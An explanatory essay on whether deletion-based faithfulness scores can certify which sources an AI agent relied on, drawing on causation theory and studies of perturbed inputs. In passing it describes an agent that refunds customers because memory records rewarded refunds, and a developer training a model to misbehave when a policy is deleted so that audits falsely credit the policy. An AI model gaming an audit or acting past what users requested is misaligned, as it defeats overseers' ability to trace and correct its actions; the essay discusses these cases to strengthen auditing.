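# Can deletion-based faithfulness metrics certify what evidence an AI agent actually used?

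## Deletion tests and AI agents

In a deletion test, an investigator removes part of an AI system's input, runs the system again and measures how much its output changes. A large change suggests that the system depended on the removed part. Researchers in natural language processing developed these tests during the 2010s, and in 2019 and 2020 they settled on the scores still in use. They first used them to check explanations of text classifiers, programs that sort a text into one of a few categories. The same scores now appear in work on AI agents, where the stakes are higher because an agent can pay out money or delete a file. Someone may later want to know which document or message led it to do so, with enough certainty to sign an audit.

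### Agents and their trajectories

An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools and set to work on a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the tools, and software engineering and customer service among the jobs. At each step of its work, the model receives text, such as a customer's question or the result of a database lookup, and produces text, which may be reasoning or a command that other software carries out.

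The ordered record of everything the agent received and did up to a decision is its trajectory, and each item it received is a source. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the history available at step *t* as

$$H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where each *o* is an observation (a user's request, a retrieved document, a tool's reply) and each *a* is an action, with the agent's written reasoning counted as an action too. The model picks its next action given this history. Apart from whatever training left in its weights, it has nothing else to go on. Real trajectories are messier than the formula. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark of 1,351 annotated trajectories, also has to find room for persistent memory, configuration states and text that describes the agent's skills.

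Auditors have an obvious reason to examine an agent's trajectory when it fails visibly, but they also care about actions that look fine. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent immediately issues a refund because its memory holds a record of past refunds that earned high scores. Nothing crashes, and the customer may well be pleased. An agent with that habit will keep refunding people who only wanted a delivery date, and an error check will never catch it.

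*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by giving agents 656 tasks and checking whether each agent had obtained the required facts before it acted. An agent asked to refund charge C2 has to look up C2; reading $49.99 from charge C1 does not count, even if both charges are for $49.99. The best overall performer, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, correctly judged 97.7% of proposed actions when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take exactly one correct action, it succeeded 60.3% of the time. The log can show that an agent acted without obtaining the evidence, but not that an agent used the evidence it obtained. An agent may look up C2 and then issue the refund for an unrelated reason, and *From Evidence to Action* acknowledges that its record of observations and actions does not establish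 what the model internally relied on.

A single action can also depend on several pieces of evidence. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a booking. The choice to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. The source an auditor needs therefore depends on whether they are asking which rule permitted the cancellation or where the booking number came from.

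Information can also influence an action without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US standards agency NIST asked how to audit agents' activity and keep their actions traceable in a request for information open until March 2026.

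### The scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The output probability of a whole action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the action gets longer. A tool call of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has an output probability of about 0.04. Researchers therefore often use the logarithm, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithm for the same call is about −3.2.

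With an agent, the investigator also has to choose which output's probability to measure. The full text of a refund call includes an amount and an order number, so deleting part of the input can lower the call's probability merely because the model would now refund a different amount. Auditors often care instead about the probability that the agent chooses the refund tool at all.

The standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The authors call such a passage a rationale, and a model or an explanation method can pick one out too. They wanted to know whether the chosen rationale had influenced the model's prediction. Building on work by Zaidan and colleagues (2007) and Yu and colleagues (2019), they proposed two measurements. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model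 *m* gives to its predicted category *j* on the input *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the rationale is deleted and the rest of the input is kept. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale was sufficient. Some later authors reverse the scale so that higher is better, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which scale each one uses. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident after text is removed.

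Many explanation methods give every token an importance score instead of picking out a passage, which raises the question of how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right)$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of five cut-offs, and $r_k$ is the text removed up to cut-off *k*. Nothing is removed at *k* = 0, so that term is zero. Suppose the five removals lower the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.90. The sum is 2.40, and dividing by the six terms gives 0.40. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, and the same formula works for sufficiency. A method scores better when it ranks the decisive tokens near the top of its list.

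The average means little without a baseline, because removing any text tends to change a model's output. On film reviews, tokens ranked at random scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness. Tokens ranked by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered inputs, scored 0.187. Only the difference of 0.129 is evidence in LIME's favor.

For agents and for systems that answer from retrieved documents, the usual tool is the leave-one-out score, which handles one source at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for a response *R* to a query *Q* with a context *C* made up of sources $s_1, s_2, \dots$ as

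$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

The investigator keeps the model's original response fixed and measures only how likely the model would have been to write it without source *i*. Scoring every source takes one pass through the model per source, plus one with the full context, which takes a lot of compute when the context is long.

### A refund agent

Suppose an agent that handles refund requests has two sources: the order record, which is the only source showing that the parcel never arrived, and a note from the customer asking for the money back. The agent issues the refund. An investigator then measures the probability of a refund three times, leaving the agent's instructions in place each time.

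| Sources present | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|
| Order record and customer note | 0.95 |
| Customer note only | 0.05 |
| Order record only | 0.93 |

If an explanation cites the order record, its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Both are close to the best possible scores. If it had cited the customer's note instead, its comprehensiveness would have been 0.02 and its sufficiency 0.90, and it would have failed on both.

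On the logarithmic scale, the leave-one-out score is log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, for the record and log(0.95/0.93), about 0.02, for the note. The logarithmic and plain probability scales agree in this case, but they can disagree. A fall from 0.001 to 0.00005 also scores about 3 on the logarithmic scale, although the plain probability drops by only 0.00095. This matters for long actions, whose output probabilities are tiny even before anything is deleted.

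A natural conclusion from these numbers is that the agent issued the refund because of the order record. The example makes this conclusion easy because no other source carries the same fact and the model is assumed to react sensibly to an input with a part missing. If a courier's email had also reported the lost parcel, the probability could have stayed high with the record gone.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and groundedness

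Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's decision depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge assumes is the program's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

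On the film reviews, the explanation that agreed more with human labels did worse on the deletion test. Attention weights, numbers inside the model that govern how much each token draws on the others, agreed more closely than LIME's scores with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement). But removing the tokens that attention ranked highest changed the classifier's output less than removing LIME's top tokens (0.129 against 0.187).

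For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in an evaluation of faithfulness. People can say which source *ought* to have mattered, but faithfulness concerns which source did. They also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, since any explanation simplifies and will be wrong about some inputs. They say that tests that erase text rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which they decline to endorse.

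Groundedness is a third property, which much commercial software calls "faithfulness". An answer is grounded if the supplied sources support it, whatever the model relied on to write it. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the documentation for a metric in an evaluation toolkit, defines the score as the number of claims in a response that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims. If the source gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March 1879 and the response says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, the source supports one of the two claims and the score is 0.5. Calculating the score doesn't involve removing any of the text or rerunning the model that wrote the response. The refund agent's statement "the parcel did not arrive" would therefore score 1 even if the agent had never used the order record.

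The confusion appears in official and commercial material. In AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance*, "Faithfulness" measures how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts. Databricks offers "Faithfulness" and "ResponseGroundedness" as separate scorers with nearly identical descriptions. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, gives the groundedness formula but describes the result as a measure of whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's outputs. An auditor who trusted that description would mistake a check on the answer's content for evidence about how the model reached it.

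A document can support a model's answer even if the model didn't use it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had the answer and then searched for a match. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations failed this test.

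Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked again with the original passage still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions about web pages. The rate depends on the model and the material, but even the lower figures are too high for an auditor to accept a citation as proof that the model used the passage.

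### Who uses deletion scores

Researchers still use comprehensiveness and sufficiency mostly to compare explanation methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applies softened versions of these metrics to Llama and Mistral models, in part because deleting whole words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of measuring falls in probability. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but with only two possible outcomes, it would not register a fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

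Leave-one-out scores serve the more practical purpose of finding the passages behind a particular answer. Much of the work on them aims to reduce the computation they require. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates the importance of every source from as few as 32 runs with parts of the context missing. *AttriBoT* gets speed-ups of more than 300 times, partly by using a small model in place of the large one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the scores to separate passages the model drew on from those it could have answered without.

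The method is newer for agents. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues include leave-one-out as a baseline for tracing agents' actions, where it takes about 41 passes through a model per audit question. Qian and colleagues give each sentence in an influential part of the trajectory a "drop" score, which is the leave-one-out score, and a "hold" score, which is sufficiency measured in logarithms with the sign reversed. They add the two scores and report the sentences with the highest totals as the evidence behind the action. For the order record, the total would be 2.94 − 0.02 = 2.92.

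Claims about what the scores measure have grown stronger over time. DeYoung and colleagues presented their scores as simple first attempts and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares model explanations across languages, describes comprehensiveness as a measure of whether the cited evidence was "causally necessary" for the prediction.

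## What it means for an agent to have used a piece of evidence

An auditor who reports that an agent used the order record could mean any of four things. The record may have been necessary, meaning the agent would have acted differently without it. It may have been sufficient, meaning the agent would have done the same with only the record and its instructions. It may have been an actual cause, the term philosophers and computer scientists use for whatever brought about a particular event. Or the model may have processed the record's content while producing its output, whether or not the output depended on it. For the refund agent with a single record of the lost parcel, all four probably hold, but once a second source reports the same loss, some can hold without the others.

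### Necessity, sufficiency and processing

Necessity is the meaning closest to a deletion test. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, the record was necessary if the agent would not have issued the refund without it. David Lewis based the best-known modern theory of causation on the same idea in 1973, describing a cause as "something that makes a difference". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis later extended the theory to chance events, which suits language models because they usually pick each token at random according to its probability. In that version, an event depends on a cause if the event's chance would have been much lower without it. The refund agent's fall from 0.95 to 0.05 easily qualifies, but an auditor would need a more exact threshold than "much lower".

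A piece of evidence can be sufficient for an action even if the agent never used it. Qian and colleagues call a sentence sufficient if it alone gives substantial support to the action, so sufficiency describes what the sentence could do. A courier's email that the agent never opened could be sufficient for a refund, because the agent would have issued the refund after reading it.

A model has processed a source's content if information from that content affected the computation that produced the output. Inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether this happened, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. For example, one program might read two reports and issue a refund if either records a lost parcel, while another stops reading at the first report of a loss. They issue refunds in exactly the same cases, but only the first always reads both reports. Jacovi and Goldberg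 found that some tests of faithfulness nevertheless assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

### Actual causes

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in some simple cases. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down. Fire B would have burned it down anyway, so fire A was not necessary, yet many juries would call fire A the cause. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. If the two fires had arrived together, each large enough to destroy the house alone, the outcome would have been overdetermined.

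Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles both patterns, and it now exists in three versions. The simplest comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An investigator starts by writing down a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that gives its value in terms of the others. A candidate is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

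1. The candidate and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, with those variables held at the values they actually had, changing the candidate would have prevented the outcome.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" could be the cause of a fire.

The second condition does most of the work. To put it in symbols, let $Y(x, w)$ be 1 if the causal model predicts the outcome when the candidate has the value $x$ and the frozen variables have the values $w$, and 0 if it does not. There must then be some alternative value $x'$ for the candidate such that

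$$Y(x', w^{*}) = 0$$

where $w^{*}$ stands for the values that the frozen variables actually had. For the house, the investigator holds fixed the fact that fire B did not burn it. With that frozen, removing fire A saves the house, so fire A is an actual cause. No fact about what happened can be frozen to make the house's fate depend on fire B.

If the investigator freezes nothing, the second condition is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore an actual cause, which Halpern proves for all three versions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that freezing facts at first looks "ad hoc", but argues that freezing everything off a path is a natural way to isolate the influence along it.

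A deletion test on a logged trajectory checks one case of the second condition, in which the investigator changes one source and freezes every other item in the log. The full definition allows any set of items to be frozen. In a trajectory of 23 steps, the median for most of Liu and colleagues' benchmark, there are about 4.2 million sets to try for a single source. Halpern proves that checking a single candidate is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to avoid such a search in the worst case.

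### Four short cases

Variations on the refund agent show how the meanings differ. For simplicity, the agent in each variation always behaves the same way on the same input.

In the simplest variation, the order record and a courier's email both report the lost parcel, and the model draws on both. Either would have been enough for the refund, so neither is necessary. Under the 2015 definition, neither is an actual cause by itself, because holding other facts fixed never makes the refund depend on one of them alone. The two together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

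Now suppose the agent checks the order record first and contacts the courier only if the record doesn't show what happened to the order. It finds the loss in the record and issues the refund. Without the record, it would have asked the courier and issued the same refund, so the record was not necessary. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that the courier sent nothing, the refund depends on the record, so the record is an actual cause and the courier's data is not.

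This works because the log records whether the agent contacted the courier. It is much harder when both reports reach the language model at once and it relies on only one. Halpern discusses a similar problem in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the causal model has variables only for the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. To identify Suzy's throw as the cause, the investigator has to add variables for whose rock hit. In a language model, the corresponding variables are somewhere inside the network, so an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell pre-emption from overdetermination by deleting sources.

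Changing a source's content can sometimes reveal more than deleting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example of Lewis's in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance, because they obey the senior officer. The soldiers would still have advanced if either one had been silent. They would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had. An investigator could run a similar test on an agent whose developer and customer have asked for the same thing, by changing each request in turn.

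A source's presence can also affect an agent's decision when its content does not. Suppose an agent refunds anyone who uploads a receipt, regardless of what is on it. Deleting the receipt stops the refund, so a deletion test gives the receipt a top score. Replacing it with someone else's receipt does not affect the refund, because the agent does not use the purchase details.

Finally, a source can have opposing effects that cancel out. In a note, a manager tells the agent to run a fraud check on a customer and ignore any warning. The check returns a warning that would normally block the refund, but the agent ignores it and issues the refund based on the order record. Without the note, the agent would have run no check, seen no warning and issued the same refund, so rerunning it from the start without the note shows no effect. If the investigator instead deletes the note from the log and leaves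 the warning in, the agent refuses the refund, which makes the note an actual cause under the 2015 definition.

| Case | Source | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Actual cause (2015)? | Content processed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports agree | Either report | No | Yes | Only together with the other | Yes |
| Courier held in reserve | Order record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Courier held in reserve | Courier's data | No | Yes | No | No |
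| Any receipt will do | Receipt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Note prompts a warning and overrides it | Manager's note | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two of the four meanings disagree in some cases. Other common explanation methods do not resolve these disagreements. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) points out that explanations based on but-for reasoning miss overdetermination and pre-emption. Shapley values measure how much an input adds, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs, but do not identify the cause of a particular event.

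### Disputes over the definition

An auditor who wants to certify actual causes has to choose a definition of causation, because theorists disagree about some of the cases that matter most. For example, when two sources agree, each is a cause by itself under Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, but only the pair is a cause under the 2015 definition.

The answer also depends on the causal model. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model of a situation but not in another, and they regard this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model is better. In an audit, two competent investigators could therefore choose different variables and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

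The manager's note raises a further problem because it has the same structure as a case Halpern discusses, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The definition makes the antidote a cause of the person's survival, which seems wrong, since the antidote also prompted the poisoning. Halpern's remedy, which develops a proposal from *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), is to disregard scenarios that are much less normal than what happened. A fraud warning that appears when nobody ran a check is arguably such a scenario, and if we disregard it, the note is not a cause. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports doubts that anyone can define normality well enough to give clear verdicts, and agents are so new that there is little agreement on what is normal for them.

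The definition also assumes that each variable's value follows with certainty from the others, but a language model's output is usually a random draw. Using probabilities instead creates another problem, because a cause can make its effect less likely. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor operates to reduce a patient's very high risk of a heart attack, and the operation itself causes one. A source that caused an answer while making it less likely would similarly have a negative deletion score.

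Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) argues that testing definitions against examples will never produce agreement, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. Beckers starts instead from the idea that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Beckers formalizes this idea as twelve definitions, one equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version. Beckers prefers a different one, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes yet another. An auditor who certifies a source as an actual cause should therefore state which definition and causal model the claim relies on.

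### One action, several bases

Even with a settled definition, the question "which source did the agent use?" can be incomplete, because the answer may depend on which part of the action the auditor is asking about. For the airline agent that cancelled a booking, the policy is a good answer for the choice of tool, and the customer's first message is a good answer for the reservation number.

On the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's account, a causal claim has four parts: one thing *rather than* another caused one outcome *rather than* another. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because of an allergy. She fell ill because she stole the cake rather than leaving without it, but not because she stole it rather than paying for it. For the airline agent, an auditor could ask why it cancelled the booking rather than leaving it alone,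 or why it cancelled this booking rather than another. The first question requires measuring the probability of any cancellation, and the second requires measuring the probability of that booking number once the agent has decided to cancel. The auditor also needs to specify what the receipt is being compared with, since comparing it with no receipt and comparing it with another receipt give different answers.

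Liu and colleagues give every item in their benchmark a written question about which policy governed an action, where a detail came from, how an earlier failure spread, or what led to unsafe behavior. They label the step where the relevant basis first took effect as the source, and later steps that carry it forward as intermediate. In one trajectory, a database reply at step 12 introduces the ZIP code 77242, and the agent reuses it at step 17 before entering it in another update. The source is step 12, although the agent could have copied the code from either step.

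Stating the question doesn't remove all the ambiguity. For 17.6% of the benchmark's items, at least one reviewer flagged another source as also plausible. The labels describe the visible trajectory, and Liu and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from causal claims about the model's internal computation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues more generally that when an event has several actual causes, the one worth citing depends on what the listener wants to know.

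### From a score to a certificate

Suppose that the auditor has chosen a question and a deletion test gives the order record a high score. A certificate is a claim about a decision backed by a procedure with a known error rate that a second auditor can reproduce. Getting from the score to a certificate that the agent used the record's content takes five premises:

1. Removal takes away the source's information and nothing else that matters.
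2. The model treats the altered input as it treated the original.
3. No other source, supplied or remembered, steps in.
4. The replayed decision is the one the agent made.
5. The score cannot move without a change in what the agent used.

Deleting the receipt violates premise 1 because it also removes the fact that the customer uploaded something. The premise can also fail because deletion removes too little. If the agent wrote "the record shows the parcel is lost" before acting, that information stays in the log after the record is deleted.

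Premise 2 concerns how the model reacts to the gap left by a deletion. An agent that sees a database lookup with no reply may conclude that the system is broken and hold off on issuing a refund. Deleting the reply would then lower the probability of a refund even if the agent had ignored the reply's contents.

Premise 3 fails when the courier's email reports the same loss, or when the model learned the relevant fact in training. This mostly affects low scores. If the refund probability drops sharply without the record, nothing else fully replaced it. But when the probability barely changes, the record may have been irrelevant or something else may have taken its place. An auditor therefore needs premise 3 more to show that the agent didn't use a source than to show that it did.

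Premise 4 can fail for ordinary reasons. The operator may have updated the model since the decision, or the log may omit part of the agent's instructions. Even with the same model and a complete log, the agent may by chance take different steps in a rerun.

Premise 5 matters because someone may want the metric to give a particular result. A developer who wants agents to appear to follow company policy could train the model to behave erratically whenever the policy is missing. Deleting the policy would then produce a large score even if the agent's ordinary decisions were based on something else. This would also violate premise 2, but an auditor who had checked premise 2 only on honestly trained models would have no warning of it.

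Premise 3 overlaps with the independence assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse. The three assumptions they identified do not cover replay or deliberate manipulation, which matter more when a score supports an audit than when it ranks explanation methods.

### Is making a difference enough?

A defender of deletion tests can answer that an audit doesn't need a theory of use, because the operator wants to know what to change. If deleting the memory of past refunds stops the agent from refunding people who only asked for a delivery date, the operator has found something to fix, whether or not philosophers would say the agent used that memory. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock similarly argues that our interest in causes is fundamentally an interest in which interventions would bring about the results we want. Courts also already use the but-for test. And since every but-for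 cause is an actual cause under all three of Halpern and Pearl's definitions, a sound finding that a source made a difference holds however most of the disputes above are resolved.

This is a good argument for acting on high scores, as long as premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 hold. It is a much weaker argument for acting on low scores. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 50 would have been enough to kill the fish. Given what the other did, neither company made a difference to whether the fish died, so an audit that checked only whether each company made a difference would clear them both.

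Some audits also enforce rules about how a decision is reached. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes Alice, whose loan application is refused because of her gender before anyone checks her credit. Her credit score would have led to the same outcome, so her gender made no difference to it, but a regulator investigating discrimination would still want to know that her gender was the reason for the refusal. Similarly, an auditor would want to know that an agent consulted a confidential medical file it was told to ignore, even if it would have made the same decision without the file.

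The defender can therefore keep difference-making as the standard, but only by no longer claiming that it shows what evidence the agent used. An auditor could certify that this agent would probably not have issued this refund without the order record, but a score near zero would not justify certifying that the agent had ignored the record.

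## How models respond to inputs with parts removed

Deleting the order record lowered the refund agent's probability of a refund from 0.95 to 0.05. The deletion removed the record's information, but it also left a gap in the log. Premises 1 and 2 hold only if the gap itself doesn't affect the result. Whether it does depends on the model and on the removal operator, the method the investigator uses to take the text out. Most of the evidence comes from image and short-text classifiers and from fairly small language models, so applying it to agents takes some inference.

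### What else a deletion changes

A deletion shortens the input, which can change how the model handles the remaining text. A model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each token, add up to 1 in any one calculation. Suppose the order record has a total weight of 0.5, the customer's note 0.3 and the agent's instructions 0.2. If an investigator cuts the record and the calculation is otherwise the same, the note's weight doubles to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the instructions' weight doubles to 0.4, although neither text has changed. This would happen even if the record had contained only filler. Cutting a long record also moves all the later text to earlier positions, and models use position when processing text.

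Deletion can also break the syntax or change the meaning of the text that remains. If a word-by-word test removes "not" from "the parcel did not arrive", the input now contains a false report that the parcel arrived. Premise 1 fails because the deletion has added information. Removing whole sources avoids most of these problems, but tools often reply in structured formats, where cutting one field can make the rest unreadable.

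Deleting part of an agent's log often leaves an obvious gap, such as a database lookup with no reply. If the investigator also deletes the lookup, the agent appears never to have checked the order, and a model trained to check an order before refunding it may repeat the lookup instead of issuing the refund. A placeholder such as "content removed" fills the gap, but the model may treat it as a sign of tampering.

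An input with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model will still output a probability, but training did little to constrain its value.

These effects can raise or lower a score. If the agent tends to pass the case to a human when confused, any damage to the log lowers the probability of a refund and inflates the score of whatever the investigator deleted. If it tends to pay out instead, the damage offsets the drop in probability from deleting an essential source, which then looks less important than it was.

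Removing parts of an input can drastically reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average color. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs. The original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

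### The out-of-distribution objection

Removing parts of an input can make it out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training data. Hooker and colleagues argued that when a model's accuracy drops on such an input, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found this argument incomplete in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that for a single trained model, the cause of the drop is unambiguous, because the investigator replaced part of the input and the prediction changed. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training. This is a strong reply in an audit, which is concerned with the deployed model.

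Their own objection concerns what people take the score to mean. They borrowed a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, who call an explanation "socially misaligned" if it conveys a different kind of information than people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence. But if the altered input is out-of-distribution, the score also reflects the random numbers that training started from and settings the designers chose for other reasons.

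Their example is a classifier that learns from a dictionary whether single words are positive or negative. To score a word's importance, an investigator replaces it with a special mask token and measures the change in the classifier's output. The task's training data contained no lone mask tokens, so the output for one is largely an accident of training. If the classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and the mask token 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.05. A second training run might produce a classifier that gives every dictionary word the same probability as the first but gives the mask token 0.30, and the importance of "superb" would then be 0.65.

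An auditor can still use the deletion test to predict what the deployed agent would do with a damaged log, but can't infer directly from that prediction which evidence the agent used when the log was intact. Large language models were trained on a lot of truncated and badly formatted text, so a shortened log probably departs less from their training data than a lone mask token did from this classifier's, though how much less would have to be tested.

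Hase and colleagues also measured how much the operator matters. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, on each of two tasks. They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways:

- cutting the tokens out and closing the gap
- replacing them with the mask token
- replacing their internal vectors with zeros
- leaving them in place but blocking the model's attention to them
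- averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes that another model generated

Since the missing tokens were the same each time, differences in accuracy came from the operator. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, zeros lowered it by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, cutting the tokens out lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over generated substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it sounds like the most natural option.

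### Deletion against replacement text

A loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily change the verdict on an explanation, because the loss might affect all explanations equally. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the verdict changes, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including two from the Llama family. The models performed four English tasks: judging the sentiment of short film-review sentences, judging the sentiment of long film reviews, sorting news by topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the e-SNLI dataset).

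For each task, the researchers ranked the tokens in 500 examples by importance, using two explanation methods. One uses attention weights, and the other uses gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each token would move the output. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with stretches of text from other examples. Before replacing tokens, they filtered out words that would give away the answer.

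They measured how much of the prediction survived with a retention score. Let $s(x)$ be the model's probability for its answer on the full input, $s(x_o^r)$ the probability when operator *o* leaves only the explanation's tokens *r*, and $s(\emptyset)$ the probability on an empty input. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_o^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

In their worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with probability 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with nothing left it is 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.22/0.28, so the two words preserve about 79% of the full text's increase in probability over the empty input.

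A small denominator can produce extreme scores. If the model had given the empty input 0.76, the same two words would have scored (0.72 − 0.76)/(0.78 − 0.76) = −2. Basu and Chakraborty therefore rely mainly on a comparison with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size, counting how often the explanation's tokens retain more of the model's original score. If the explanation's tokens beat 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

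The results for five combinations show how much the operator can matter:

| Model and task | Explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | Attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |

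On e-SNLI, Llama 3.2's attention weights did worse than random tokens when tested with replacement text, though an auditor who used only deletion would have judged them an excellent guide to the model's decisions. The gradient explanation's score for the same model and task barely changed, so replacement text does not simply make the task harder for every explanation. The two methods looked about equally good with deletion but were 41 points apart with replacement text.

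The 44-point gap is an outlier, however. Across the 21 pairings of a model with one of the three short-text tasks, attention scored higher with deletion in 14, and the median difference was only 1.7 points. The choice of operator usually matters little, but an auditor cannot tell in advance when it will matter more.

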